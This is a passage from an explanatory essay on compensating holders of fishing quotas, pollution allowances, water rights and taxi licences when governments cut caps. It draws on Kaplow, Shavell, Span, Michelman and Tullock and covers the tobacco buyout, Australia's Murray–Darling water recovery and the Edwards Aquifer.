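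Insurance could solve this without causing moral hazard. At a 10% risk, an insurer charging the expected loss would ask $13 million to cover the ship's earnings, leaving the owner a certain profit of $17 million. At a 30% risk, the premium would be $39 million, and she would lose $9 million if she built. Insurance would protect her in both cases, but she would build only when the ship was worth building. She pays no premium for government compensation, so it protects her without showing her the cost of the risk.

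According to *Uncompensated Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, prominent scholars have argued on these grounds that the state need not compensate owners at all. In their view, owners would buy private insurance instead, which would reduce moral hazard and administrative costs. But Masur and Nash (2010) conclude that private markets cannot provide adequate insurance against legal change because insurers cannot price it, so any relief has to come from governments.

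In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008), the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell opposed compensating people for legal change as a form of insurance, because private insurance markets existed. In *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, however, he states that private insurance against legal change is largely unavailable. The main reason is that the losses are correlated. A fire usually damages one boat, and an insurer can cover the loss from the other boats' premiums, but a lower cap affects every boat in the fishery on the same day.

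The absence of insurance does not by itself justify compensation. Shavell would instead make the legal change milder so that people bear less risk. On this view, a regulator who would ideally cut a cap from 1,000 units to 700 might stop at 750. The government avoids paying compensation, but some of the harm that prompted the cut continues.

Another possibility, which Span raises, is a compensation fund that holders pay into, so that they would have to insure themselves. Kaplow likewise prefers compulsory insurance to free relief where people underestimate a risk, as they tend to with serious floods. In the ship example, contributions would have to rise with the value of the equipment covered to preserve the incentive not to overbuild. A flat charge on each unit of quota would raise the same money without discouraging anyone from building one ship too many.

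### Cuts that are not justified

Most of Kaplow's case against relief explicitly assumes that the government makes good decisions, and he adds that relief can be beneficial when it weakens a bad reform. A government might encourage a company to build a ship, then cut the cap to please a rival industry after the company has spent the money. Building less does not help society avoid this kind of loss, because it comes from the government's conduct rather than from the fish stock.

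Suppose the 30% chance of a cut consists of a 20% chance of a justified cut and a 10% chance of an opportunistic one. The company expects $91 million and does not build. If a duty to pay would stop the government from making opportunistic cuts, only the 20% risk would remain, and the ship's expected value would rise to $104 million. It would then be worth building, so the promise improves the decision. If the chance of a justified cut is instead 25% and that of an opportunistic one is 5%, the expected value without opportunistic cuts is $97.5 million. The ship is still not worth building, but full compensation leads the company to build it.

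Whether to promise compensation for equipment therefore depends on how much investors can trust the regulator. A promise limited to opportunistic cuts would be ideal, but governments seldom admit to making them. Someone would have to judge the regulator's motives afterwards, which is hard because the same cut may both benefit a rival and protect fish stocks.

### Exempting existing equipment

Governments often protect old investments by exempting them from a new rule, at no cost to the treasury. Shavell calls this grandfathering, although it differs from giving existing users free entitlements. Kaplow treats such exemptions as another form of relief that affects incentives in much the same way as compensation. Shavell replies that exemptions are sometimes efficient, for reasons unrelated to insurance or fairness.

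His argument starts from equipment that already reduces some of the risk. Suppose a firm has a safety device that keeps the risk of an accident at 7%, and regulators learn that an accident would cause $700,000 of harm. A new device would cost $20,000 and reduce the risk to 5%. Replacing the old device would prevent only $14,000 of expected harm, so the firm should keep it. A new firm with no device should install the better one. If the harm is instead $900,000, and a $22,000 device would reduce the risk to 4%, replacing the old device would prevent $27,000 of expected harm, so the existing firm should switch too.

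Resale value and disruption can change whether an exemption is worthwhile. In the first case, if the firm could sell its old device for $10,000, replacing it would cost only $10,000 net, and the exemption would no longer make sense. In the second case, if switching caused $8,000 of disruption, the total cost would be $30,000 and the exemption would be worthwhile. The argument for exempting a trawler that can move to another fishery is therefore weaker than the argument for exempting a plant with no other use.

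Exemptions can also last too long. The Clean Air Act of 1970 spared existing American power plants from the standards it set for new ones. Nearly four decades later, when Shavell wrote, many of those plants were still running and produced most of the air pollution from electricity generation. As a plant ages, it costs more to maintain, and better technology makes replacing its equipment more valuable, so Shavell would have set a time limit on the exemption or required evidence for continuing it. He adds that incumbents favor exemptions out of self-interest, which may explain why there are so many.

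He limits the argument to rules that require particular precautions. Where people pay for the harm they cause, through strict liability or a pollution tax, he agrees with Kaplow that nobody should be exempt. An owner who faces the full cost will replace old equipment only when that is cheaper than keeping it.

A tradeable cap seems closer to the tax, although Shavell does not discuss tradeable caps. A factory owner whose new scrubber would cost $20,000 and save her $14,000 in allowances will keep the old scrubber and buy the allowances. She doesn't need an exemption to make that choice, and exempting her from a cut would force other firms to cut their emissions more. Shavell's case for exemptions is stronger for the rules that often accompany a cap, such as a requirement to use a new type of net.

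### The race to build

An exemption for equipment in place by a certain date gives people a reason to install it before then, and free allocation based on past use has a similar effect. In the ship example, with a 30% chance of a cut, the expected return rises from $91 million to $106 million if building the ship before the baseline date also wins the company quota worth $15 million. The company then builds a ship it would not otherwise have built, and it may help create the excess fishing that the cap is meant to stop.

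Regulators can prevent this by choosing a baseline date that has already passed, which works best when nobody expected it. Once people have seen a regulator reward past use, they may fish or build more in any unregulated area where a cap seems likely, and regulators have to keep changing the criteria to stay ahead of them.

Holders of existing entitlements may also hurry to use them before a cut. Span considers a holder who has used 85 of 100 units when the regulator announces a 20% cut. If the regulator can take only unused units, this holder loses 15, while a holder who has used none loses 20. The regulator can remove this advantage by taking the other five units from the first holder's next allocation.

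Development rights are harder to deal with because an owner who has used them to build a house has no next allocation. Compensation for unused rights would give owners less reason to rush to build. Span thinks this argument for a guarantee is stronger in land programmes than in fishing or pollution programmes. Compensation that covered only finished buildings would make the rush worse.

### The government's decision

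A promise to pay also affects the officials who set the cap. Supporters of compensation often cite fiscal illusion, the claim that governments ignore costs they do not pay. Suppose a cut would cost holders $100 million and give the public $80 million in benefits. Officials who look only at their own budget might make the cut, but they probably wouldn't if they had to pay holders the $100 million.

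The duty to compensate can also block a cut whose benefits exceed its cost. If the benefits were $150 million, spread among a million people, each person would gain $150 and might hardly notice. Officials would still have to find $100 million for compensation, and might decide that the cut was not worth the trouble. A legislature in that position may leave the cap alone or even raise it, as Texas did with an over-allocated aquifer.

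Span argues that the fiscal illusion argument relies too heavily on comparing the government to a private company. Taxpayers pay the compensation and the public receives the benefits, so officials personally have little stake in either, and Span sees no reason to assume that they neglect the costs more than the benefits. He cites Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey, who think that laws with widely spread benefits and concentrated costs are already too hard to pass, and that a duty to compensate adds another obstacle.

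Paying compensation has its own costs, so a measure can be worthwhile even if society will not pay the losers in full, contrary to what some writers have suggested. Someone has to value the claims, and the taxes that fund the payments distort other decisions. Span cites an estimate that such costs can reach a quarter of the compensation when governments compulsorily buy property. A cut that brings benefits of $110 million and costs holders $100 million has a net gain of $10 million. If paying the holders uses up another $25 million, the cut and the payment together have a net loss of $15 million.

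### Which holders can protect themselves?

Span concludes that most programmes should not guarantee compensation, because most holders have enough political influence to obtain it when they deserve it. He relies on public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics, and in particular on Mancur Olson's work on how groups organise. Successful lobbying benefits even the group members who did none of it, so members are tempted to leave the work to others. Small groups with a lot at stake overcome this temptation more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

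Industrial polluters fit this description well because they are few, have money, and already have industry organisations. Fishers in a single fishery are also few, live near one another, and depend on the catch for their living. Their opponents are mainly taxpayers and members of the public with a general interest in clean air or healthy seas. Span adds that a proportional cut unites an industry, because every firm loses the same percentage. He therefore expects governments to cut too rarely and compensate too readily. A guarantee would change the outcome mainly where compensation was such a poor idea that even a well-organised industry could not obtain it.

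Span makes an exception for undeveloped land, where he thinks a guarantee may be justified. In a programme of tradeable development rights, some owners have already built and others have not. Suburban homeowners may want less building nearby, and a shortage of new houses raises the value of their own. They can outvote the owners of empty plots, who may live elsewhere and have never organised. However, Span notes that builders and estate agents often side with landowners in cities, and that landowners may be the majority in the countryside. He would also consider a guarantee for fishers whose shares the regulator gives to other fishers, since this divides the industry.

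The theory fits the peanut farmers, who were paid without having any constitutional right to it. It fits American Pelagic less well, because a single company with so much at stake should have found it easy to organise, yet it lost its permits. Span could answer that Congress singled out one ship, while his argument concerns cuts that affect everyone. He thinks selective treatment is rare and conspicuous, and that a general guarantee of compensation is too blunt a remedy for it.

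Span also assumes that a proportional cut is unlikely to leave any firm better off. This is wrong for firms whose wealth is mostly in entitlements when demand is inelastic, as in the earlier example with the steeper demand curve. Quota owners who expect to gain have no reason to fight the cut, so boat owners who lease quota from others lose their most powerful allies in opposing it. A guarantee covering the market value of entitlements would not help these boat owners either, because they own none.

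Where Span is right about politics, his conclusion creates a problem for the economic case against compensation. Kaplow warns that people learn to ignore a government that says it will not pay and then regularly does. If organised industries usually obtain compensation, investors will count on it even without a guarantee, and the moral hazard will return. In one respect this could be worse than a written promise. A statute can limit payment to the market value of the quota, which gives nobody a reason to build another ship, but an owner who lobbies after the cut can ask the government to pay for the ship as well.

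## Is it fair to leave the loss with the holder?

Whether it is fair to refuse compensation depends partly on how large the loss is and how many people share it, and partly on how the holder came to own the entitlement. An industry that wins compensation by lobbying may deserve it less than a holder without a lobby.

### When refusing to pay costs too much

In *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, the Harvard legal scholar Michelman (1967) argued that the rules American courts used to decide compensation claims often gave unfair results. A government that took a foot or two of unused roadside land usually had to pay for it, but one that rerouted traffic and ruined a shop might owe nothing. He proposed comparing two costs instead.

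Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources needed to settle the claims and any similar ones. They exclude the compensation itself, which only transfers money from one person to another. Demoralisation costs are the distress that losers and their sympathisers feel on learning that nobody will pay, plus the lost production if they and others who fear the same treatment work or invest less. Under Michelman's test, the government should pay compensation when demoralisation costs exceed settlement costs. It should drop the measure if even the smaller of the two exceeds the measure's net benefit.

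Suppose a lower cap costs 10,000 holders $200 each. If settling each claim costs $150 and refusing to pay causes resentment that does $50 of harm per holder, the government should not pay, because paying would incur $1.5 million in settlement costs to avoid $500,000 of harm. Now suppose the same $2 million loss falls on four holders, who lose $500,000 each. Settling their claims might cost $80,000 in all, and refusing could bankrupt them and scare off other investors, so under the same test, the government should pay.

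Nobody can measure demoralisation this precisely. Michelman accepted that asking claimants would not work, because they may not know the answer and have reason to exaggerate it. He looked instead at the circumstances in which ordinary people would feel exploited. A 5% cut across a fishery should cause little resentment, because every holder gives up the same percentage and benefits if the stock recovers. The limit on Mr Mott's salmon catch was more likely to cause resentment, because he lost his living while the hobbyists lost almost nothing. Michelman would also have asked whether the cut was clearly worthwhile, since people resent a sacrifice more when its purpose is doubtful.

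Michelman suggested that a regulator's decision discourages people more than a storm that causes an equal loss, because storms strike at random while a majority acts on purpose and may choose the same victims again. People therefore put effort into protecting themselves from the majority. He presented this as an assumption needed to make sense of existing practice and did not claim to have shown that it was true.

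He also offered a version of the test that does not depend on how upset people become. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, he imagined a claimant who considers how a general practice would treat people like him over many years. Paying for every loss would prevent some worthwhile measures, while never paying would expose people to ruin. A fisher with 30 years of work ahead might accept 5% cuts without compensation if they keep the stock healthy, but he would hardly accept a rule that could end his livelihood without compensation.

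The two versions can give different answers. Michelman describes officials who ban travel across a wilderness, which forces the owner of a small hunting and fishing camp to close it. If few people hear about the case, refusing to pay may cause little demoralisation, but he thought fairness clearly required payment.

### Who kept the gain?

Neither version deals much with a holder who received the entitlement as a gift. *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (Holcombe, 2019) summarises the economist Gordon Tullock's 1975 idea of the transitional gains trap. When a government restricts entry to a trade, the price of a licence rises to reflect all the extra profit people expect from it, so later buyers earn only a normal return. *Is Tullock Correct about Sunday Closing Laws?* (Moorhouse, 1984) quotes Tullock's conclusion that these buyers will usually suffer if the government cancels the privilege,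 although they seldom made exceptional profits from it.

An entitlement that yields $10,000 a year forever is worth $200,000 at a discount rate of 5%. Someone who buys it for $200,000 earns 5%, the same return they could have earned elsewhere. The table shows how three holders stand after a rule change halves the value of their entitlements, ignoring income they have already received.

| How the holder got it | Price paid | Value now minus price paid | Who received the original $200,000 of value |
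|---|---|---|---|
| Free from the state | $0 | +$100,000 | The holder |
| At a state auction | $200,000 | −$100,000 | The public |
| Second-hand, from the first recipient | $200,000 | −$100,000 | The first recipient |

The auction buyer has the strongest claim to the missing $100,000, because the public would only be returning part of what he paid it. The second-hand buyer has lost just as much, but he paid the seller, so if the state compensates him, taxpayers pay for a gain they never received. The first recipient has the weakest claim, because he is still better off than if the state had given him nothing.

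Anderson and colleagues would object to treating the first recipient's $200,000 as a gift, because they credit much of a fishery's value to the people who work it. That is a good reason to treat a pioneer better than the table suggests, but a weaker reason to do the same for a firm that qualified for free quota only by catching a lot in the regulator's chosen baseline years.

Second-hand buyers may also have paid less because they knew the risk. If buyers saw a one-in-four chance that a $200,000 entitlement would lose half its value, it would sell for $175,000. If the cut then happened and the buyer received $100,000 in compensation, they would have $200,000 in total, a $25,000 profit from a risk already reflected in the price. Michelman compares refusing to compensate such a buyer to refusing a refund on a losing sweepstakes ticket.

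### The tobacco buyout

When the United States ended its tobacco quotas, the government dealt with many kinds of holder at once. As with the peanut programme, it removed a restriction rather than tightening a cap, so no rise in the price of quota offset the owners' losses.

From 1938 the government limited how much tobacco each farm could sell and supported the price. High prices drove buyers to cheaper foreign leaf, which led to smaller quotas (Capehart 2005, *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End*). Many owners no longer grew tobacco and rented their quota to people who did. Around two thirds of those who owned quotas for flue-cured tobacco, one of the main types, did not grow it themselves (Brown 2013, *The End of the Tobacco Transition Payment Program*).

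In October 2004 Congress voted to end the tobacco quota system after that year's crop. It paid owners $7 for each pound of quota they had held in 2002 and growers $3 for each pound they had worked that year, both in ten annual instalments. A landlord with 10,000 pounds of quota would receive $70,000 and his tenant $30,000, while an owner who grew his own tobacco would receive all $100,000. The Congressional Research Service (2005) describes the payments as compensation for lost rents and help in moving to a free market.

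The total was about $9.6 billion, of which owners were due $6.7 billion. Virginia Tech (2005) estimated that there were 416,000 quota owners, 359,000 of them landlords. Brown's figures imply an average owner payment of about $17,400 over the ten years, but the average was $6,800 in Tennessee and $167,000 in Florida.

The *Tobacco Transition Payment Program* rule (Federal Register, 2005) generally gave the owner's payment to whoever owned the farm on 22 October 2004. A family that had held its quota since 1938 received the same rate as someone who had bought a farm and its quota the year before. Tullock's argument would favor the recent buyer. But tracing 66 years of sales and inheritances for some 400,000 owners would have cost a great deal relative to the average payment of $17,400. Michelman's concern for settlement costs supports the flat rate, even though that rate was generous to some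 heirs.

Congress also paid tenants, who would have received nothing under a scheme based only on ownership. Their losses are harder to judge because they no longer had to rent quota. Capehart expected leaf prices to fall by 30% to 40%, partly because growers would no longer pay that rent. A tenant who had bought barns and machinery could still lose money if the price of leaf fell by more than he saved in rent.

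Manufacturers and importers paid for the buyout in proportion to their domestic sales. Brown calculates that the 2005 payments came to about five cents for each pack of cigarettes sold, and thinks the companies probably passed much of this on to smokers. Charging the companies was somewhat fair, since they could now buy cheaper leaf. Smokers got something in return only if the companies passed on some of that saving too.

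Many older growers used the money to retire. The number of tobacco farmers fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,234 in 2007, although Brown attributes part of the fall to how the earlier census counted owners who shared a grower's risk. *Kentucky tobacco farmers provide model for deregulation, increased production and profit* (2012) reports a University of Illinois study which found that the number of farms in Kentucky fell from just over 40,000 to just over 8,500 in ten years, while productivity rose by 44%. If quotas had held productivity down, ending them had a benefit to set against the owners' losses.

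The buyout payments then attracted second-hand buyers too. By 2012 owners and growers had sold about a third of the payments for lump sums to financial institutions, which considered them as safe as government debt. In 2013 the White House budget office decided that general spending cuts should reduce the last instalment by up to 7.2%, or more than $68 million. When Brown wrote, congressional offices expected to reverse the decision.

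### Taxi licences

Taxi licences are a standard example of Tullock's trap. According to a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, a popular view among economists is that limits on the number of taxis gave a windfall to the first generation of licence owners. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, argued that New York could no longer open its cab trade because doing so would wipe out the savings of drivers who had bought their licences, known as medallions. Phasing out the limit would not solve the problem, since few people would buy an asset certain to lose value.

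Dublin, which was short of taxis, gave new licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers. If doubling the number of licences halves their price from €80,000 to €40,000, an operator who receives a second licence still has €80,000 worth of licences. Newcomers, rather than taxpayers, fund this compensation. Kay thought this eased the problem without removing it. The newcomers have also paid for their licences, and would lose money if the city issued more.

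Kay wrote before ride-hailing apps let drivers without taxi licences compete for much of the same work. Owners kept their licences but lost much of the protection from competition that had made them valuable. Michelman's distinction between deliberate and accidental losses is hard to apply to their loss, because new technology made the competition possible but governments decided whether to allow it.

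A government that wants to help could pay a fixed sum for each licence or reduce the debts of people who borrowed to buy one. Fixed payments are simple, but they give most to the largest fleets, including any that got their licences cheaply decades ago. Debt relief is more likely to reach the recent buyers whom Tullock had in mind, though it does nothing for a driver who bought a licence with savings.

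### The case against paying

Many people think the scarcity rent from a public resource belongs to the public. Anderson and his colleagues cite the economist Daniel Bromley, who would have the government tax away the excess profit from fishing quotas. Macinko and Bromley regard a quota as an assigned share of the catch that works without being private property. On this view, a holder who received quota free has been using something that belongs to others, and compensation would pay him for giving it back.

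The argument is harder to apply to someone who bought the quota, unless they knew that the state might reduce it. Michelman thought a clear warning could justify refusing compensation. He observed that people still compete for liquor licences, although the government can make their investments worthless. Refusing them compensation does not make homeowners fear for their houses, because the warning covers only a narrow class of property.

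The government also has to act consistently with its warning. Michelman cites a New Jersey court that was unwilling to enforce a strict zoning rule against a buyer who knew about it, because the town seemed to grant exceptions to anyone who asked. American fishing law explicitly denies holders a right to compensation, but routine renewals make the warning less convincing. Michelman was also wary of officials who use warnings to avoid paying. He describes one who spent ten years discouraging building along a planned highway so that the land would be cheaper to buy.

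Another objection to compensation is that it rewards the people who caused the overuse. Under grandfathering, a boat that caught 400 tonnes a year receives four times as much quota as one that caught 100. If the regulator later cuts both quotas by 20% and pays $50 a tonne, the first owner gets $4,000 and the second gets $1,000, although the first did more to deplete the stock. Michelman accepts that someone who opens a brickworks beside existing houses should get nothing when the city closes it, because he took away his neighbours' comfort without their consent.

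Michelman took the opposite view in the case of a brickmaker who had started work far from any houses. The city later grew around him and ordered him to stop, which reduced the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000. Michelman considered it outrageous to refuse compensation, since the business had harmed nobody when it began. The same reasoning applies to a fisher who built up his catch when scientists thought the stock was healthy, but not to one who expanded after surveys showed a decline.

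Michelman suggests that even if the brickmaker should have seen the conflict coming at some point and stopped investing, he could still claim the difference between the land's value at that point and its value under the ban. If the land was worth $500,000 when the city's expansion toward it became obvious and $60,000 under the ban, he could claim $440,000. For fishing quotas, the corresponding date might be the publication of the first survey to show a serious decline.

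### Workers and communities

A deckhand has a better claim than many quota holders on these grounds. He received no free quota and did not decide how much the boat caught, yet he may lose his whole income. The tobacco law nevertheless paid owners and growers but included no separate payment for hired workers.

Michelman's test helps to explain why governments leave workers out. A register shows who owns a quota and sales show what it is worth, but a deckhand's loss is harder to measure because it depends on how quickly he finds other work and what it pays. Once the state compensates him, the packer, the net maker and the owner of the harbour café can make similar claims, which add to settlement costs. Michelman also assumed that losing a distinct thing one owns hurts more than a general fall in wealth, though he considered this the most doubtful of the assumptions behind the courts' approach.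 That assumption is a poor reason to ignore a deckhand, because his job is just as distinct a thing to lose.

The problem of cost can be solved. Congress avoided valuing each tobacco farm by paying a fixed rate per pound, and a government could pay workers a fixed sum for each month that payroll records show they worked. Any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but so was paying whoever owned a farm on 22 October 2004. Governments may reply that unemployment benefits already cover workers who lose their jobs for any reason. Those benefits can replace wages for a time, but they do not restore the value of skills useful only on a fishing boat.

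Workers also have less political influence than owners. Span's account of small, organised industries does not fit deckhands who move between boats or leave the trade. They may rely on owners to oppose a cut, but owners have much less reason to oppose it if the government compensates them.

Towns have a similar difficulty, because no single resident owns what the town loses. Anderson and his colleagues cite Bonnie McCay, who worries that tradeable quotas concentrate the industry and weaken fishing communities. She would give the rights to the communities. A town that held the quota could claim payment for a cut and decide how to share the money. Anderson and his colleagues reply that quotas given out for free help small firms survive because they provide money to invest, which should slow the concentration.

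The tobacco buyout did bring money to rural areas. Owners and growers in North Carolina received $392 million in 2005, more than twice what the state received that year from its settlement with tobacco manufacturers. Capehart expected tobacco growing to leave the state's Piedmont region for flatter land better suited to machines. A landowner living in the Piedmont might have spent the payments there and kept some local businesses going. But the bills that led to the buyout expressly included absentee owners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*. Those owners could spend the money where they lived instead.

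## How have cuts to water rights been paid for?

Congress decided what to pay tobacco growers only when it abolished their quotas. In 2004 Australia's governments tried to settle this in advance for water, with a risk-sharing rule that divides the cost of future cuts between irrigators and government. Texas and England had also issued more rights than their rivers and aquifers could support, but they had no such rule. Texas raised its cap to match the permits it had issued. England has told rights holders that from 2028 it will make many cuts without compensating them.

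### Australia's risk-sharing rule

The rule is part of the *Intergovernmental Agreement on a National Water Initiative*, which Australia's national government, known as the Commonwealth, made with most of the states and territories. The agreement defines a water entitlement as a perpetual or open-ended share of the water available for use from a particular river or aquifer. A holder can sell, lease, bequeath or mortgage the share, and officials can cancel it only if the holder has clearly breached its conditions. Governments can still reduce the total amount of water that the shares divide, and the reason for the reduction determines who bears the loss.

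Holders bear all of a reduction caused by a changing climate, drought or bushfire. Governments bear all of a reduction caused by a change in policy, such as a new environmental objective. Until 2014, holders also bore all of a reduction made because scientists had learned that a river could sustain less extraction than they had thought. Under water plans that begin or come up for renewal after 2014, holders bear only the first 3% of such a reduction in each ten-year period. The state bears one third of the part between 3% and 6% and the Commonwealth two thirds, and they split anything above 6% equally.

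Suppose an irrigator's share normally yields 1,000 megalitres a year, and better knowledge leads to a 10% cut. He loses 100 megalitres and bears the first 30 himself. The state is responsible for 10 of the next 30 and the Commonwealth for 20, and they share responsibility for the last 40 equally. The table compares this with the same cut made for other reasons.

| Reason for a cut of 100 megalitres | Holder bears | Governments bear |
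|---|---|---|
| Drier climate | 100 | 0 |
| Better knowledge | 30 | 70 (state 30, Commonwealth 40) |
| New government policy | 0 | 100 |

These clauses divide water but set no price for it. At A$5,000 a megalitre, roughly what the government paid in a large purchase in 2026, the irrigator would bear A$150,000 of the loss and governments would owe the other A$350,000.

The rule deals sensibly with some of the incentives that Kaplow and Span worried about. Someone deciding whether to plant an orchard has to allow for drought, because nobody will pay for water lost to it. A government that wants to cut irrigation to please another industry has to pay compensation. Because what governments owe depends on the size of the entitlement, a farmer gets no more for having planted trees that need the water.

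The ten-year periods give a government that is short of money a reason to lower the cap slowly, even if the river needs the water now. If it cuts allocations by 9% at once because of new research, holders bear 3 percentage points and governments bear 6. If it makes three cuts of 3%, each in a different period, holders bear all of them.

It can also be hard to decide why a cut was necessary. Suppose hydrologists recommend taking 10% less from a river because less rain is falling and because its wetlands need more water than previously thought. If officials attribute the whole cut to better knowledge, holders bear 3 percentage points of it. If they attribute 4 points to climate and 6 to knowledge, holders bear 7. The agreement requires improvements in knowledge to be "bona fide", but a new climate model can both improve knowledge and provide evidence of a drier climate, so an honest official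 could classify the cut either way.

The rule covers future reductions, with a large exception for those needed to fix over-allocation that governments already knew about, which the agreement left to separate plans. Irrigators had little constitutional protection, since the High Court held in *ICM Agriculture v Commonwealth* (2009) that replacing groundwater licences with smaller ones was not an acquisition of property.

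### Buying the water back

Much of the known over-allocation was in the Murray–Darling Basin, Australia's largest river system. The Basin Plan of 2012 lowered the limits on how much water users could take. The Commonwealth set out to acquire entitlements equal to the reduction, from willing sellers or through irrigation works that saved water, and to use that water for the rivers. In principle, governments could have cut every irrigator's allocation instead. Under the approach they chose, an irrigator who does not sell keeps the same share as before.

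Law Insider's *Risk assignment* reproduces a clause from several intergovernmental agreements that makes the Commonwealth responsible only for the gap between the old limits and the new ones. If the Commonwealth acquires enough water to close the gap, it does not have to cut anyone's allocation to meet the new limits, and the 3% and 6% steps do not apply. This is more generous to holders than the formula. Taxpayers pay for the entire reduction, and remaining holders gain from the higher price of water, as the holder in the earlier example did when the state bought 200 units from others.

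The full target is 3,200 gigalitres (billion litres) of surface water a year, according to the Parliament of Australia's mid-2025 briefing, *Water recovery in the Murray Darling*. The Commonwealth has to recover 2,075 gigalitres to bring use down to the limits, and another 450 for further environmental benefits. Governments subtracted the other 675 from what they had to recover. They subtracted 605 in the southern Basin, on condition that states completed projects to achieve the same environmental results with less water, and 70 in the north in return for other works.

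Irrigators say the Basin Plan has recovered more than 2,700 gigalitres of water, on top of 875 gigalitres recovered before it began, according to the Narrandera Argus article *Basin Plan Review must secure Australia's food and fibre future*. Their council calculates that users now divert only 25% of average inflows.

The briefing cites evidence that purchases are "by far the quickest and most cost-effective way" to recover water. Under the 2004 agreement, governments were also to choose between methods mainly on cost-effectiveness, while seeking to manage the social and economic effects. But from 2015 a cap limited Commonwealth purchases, and in 2020 the government promised to make no more. It could pursue the extra 450 gigalitres only through efficiency projects that met strict social and economic tests. Parliament had set up a A$1.775 billion fund for that target in 2014, and by June 2024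 the fund had recovered 26 gigalitres.

The Water Amendment (Restoring Our Rivers) Act 2023 removed the cap on purchases and let the government buy water toward the extra 450 gigalitres. It also moved the deadline for the whole Plan from June 2024 to December 2027. Every Basin government except Victoria's had agreed to the new approach in August 2023. The government had already held its first open tender since 2015, and in 2024 it opened the first tender for the 450 gigalitres.

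Purchases are quicker than efficiency projects, but they are not cheap. In June 2026 the Commonwealth bought almost 86 gigalitres for more than A$430 million, or about A$5,000 a megalitre, according to the Narrandera Argus article *RAMJO says $430 million water buyback shows Basin communities being ignored*. At that price, 450 gigalitres would cost about A$2.25 billion, well above the A$1.775 billion in the fund. This is a rough estimate because prices vary with the reliability and location of the entitlement, but the full target was also expected to cost more than the budget, according to the parliamentary briefing.

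A large buyer also affects market prices. The briefing warns of "significant disruption to water markets" and predicts that the effects on water prices and farm output will grow with the volume recovered. Earlier recovery had already raised prices in the southern Basin, which increased costs for growers who rent water each season.

### What happens to the towns

Paying holders the market price does not compensate other people who lose from a cut, and the strongest objections in the Basin have come on their behalf. The Riverina and Murray Joint Organisation, which represents local councils, argued after the June purchase that food processors, transport firms and schools depend on irrigation. It says the water available to users in the southern connected Basin has fallen by 37%, and wants all further water recovery to stop until governments have assessed the effects on each area.

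The parliamentary briefing finds that using less water can harm some communities, especially small and remote ones that rely on irrigated farming. A government assessment in June 2024 found both positive and negative effects, depending on the community. A large town with a hospital and other industries can cope with losing some irrigation more easily than a small town with one rice mill.

Cotton Australia, the growers' association, says each megalitre of water grows about 1.5 to 2 bales of cotton, worth roughly A$1,000 in total (Crosby, 2026, *'Enough's enough'*). At that rate, taking 45 gigalitres from cotton would reduce gross sales by about A$45 million a year. Farmers would lose less than that because they would no longer spend money on seed, fuel and labour, but much of that money went to local suppliers and workers, so the town would lose it. The seller might spend the purchase money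 locally, use it to pay off a bank loan, or retire to the coast.

Crosby also quotes Rob Houghton, a grower in Leeton, who says irrigators there invested heavily in automated, water-saving equipment that now costs them too much to leave idle. The irrigators had done what governments asked, but some of that equipment became a stranded asset when less water was available.

Shared channels can become stranded in a similar way. If 100 equal farms split a channel's running costs of A$1 million a year, each pays A$10,000. If 20 sell their water and leave, the other 80 pay A$12,500 each. To address this problem, the 2004 agreement allowed charges such as exit fees, provided they did not become a barrier to trade. With an exit fee, the departing seller pays some of the cost that would otherwise fall on the neighbours.

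The government created the A$300 million Sustainable Communities Program for the towns themselves. That is less than it spent on a single water purchase in June 2026. It added A$50 million when it announced further purchases in December. Matt Linnegar of Cotton Australia welcomed the money but doubted that it could replace the jobs and business that cotton brings.

### The Basin in late 2026

The December announcement was for another 45 gigalitres, including 10 from the northern Basin. The opposition's policy is to buy no more water. Its water spokesman, Michael McCormack, claimed that governments had cancelled 14 of the projects meant to replace water recovery in the south, leaving a shortfall of 265 gigalitres. He said the minister would not rule out purchases to fill it. Buying that much water at A$5,000 a megalitre would cost about A$1.3 billion.

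Governments had in effect let irrigators keep water in advance by counting on savings from projects that might never be finished. By mid-2025 states had completed 13 projects, worth an estimated 290 of the promised 605 gigalitres, and 12 others were unlikely to meet their deadline. The Murray–Darling Basin Authority, which oversees the Plan, must compare promised and actual savings by 31 December 2026, and governments must recover more water if the projects fall short.

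The Authority is conducting the first full review of the Plan since 2012. According to MDBA (2026), it published a discussion paper in February, took submissions until May, and planned to deliver its recommendations for the next ten years at the end of the year. In FreshPlaza's *VFF calls to halt water buybacks over limited gains*, Victorian farmers point out that, according to the discussion paper, recovering the remaining water, then about 550 gigalitres, would marginally improve only 13 of 115 environmental indicators. They would rather spend the money on fish passages, habitat and erosion control.

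The figure is a good reason to examine the next purchase closely, but it does not show that the rivers have enough water. Low bridges and private land along the rivers limit how much environmental water managers can send onto floodplains, so extra water may do little until governments remove those obstacles. The South Australian Government (2026), whose state is at the downstream end of the system, argues that the review has not adequately tested whether the limits are sustainable, and wants more modelling of climate risk. Bulling (2026), in *Water Act review*, makes a similar complaint about a separate review of the law behind the Plan. She notes that in 2019 a South Australian royal commission found serious legal and scientific problems with how officials had set the original limits.

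That second review published its interim report on 5 November 2026 and will finish in February, according to New England Times' *Basin review names urgent reforms* (2026). Inside Water's *The Basin Plan review to test water limits against climate change* describes new modelling of whether the limits can hold under hotter, drier conditions. If either review leads to lower limits, the risk-sharing rule in the 2004 agreement may finally become important. Under that rule, irrigators would bear any reduction due to climate without payment, after more than a decade in which governments bought the water they wanted. Ministers might well find that hard to enforce. They have also committed to renewing the agreement, as *Consultation on the draft principles of a National Water Agreement* records, so the rule could change before anyone applies it.

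### Texas raises the cap

The Edwards Aquifer is water-bearing limestone in central Texas that supplies San Antonio, waters farms to the west and feeds springs where several endangered species live. In 1993, after the Sierra Club won a federal lawsuit over those species, the Texas legislature created the Edwards Aquifer Authority to issue pumping permits. The Edwards Aquifer Authority Act capped permitted pumping at 450,000 acre-feet a year and lowered the cap to 400,000 starting in 2008. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep, or about 1.2 megalitres.

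The same Act guaranteed existing users a minimum. An irrigator, for instance, was entitled to at least two acre-feet for every acre he had irrigated in any one year between June 1972 and May 1993. Nobody had checked that these guarantees would fit under the cap, and they did not. Permits eventually came to about 572,000 acre-feet, 122,000 above the first cap and 172,000 above the second.

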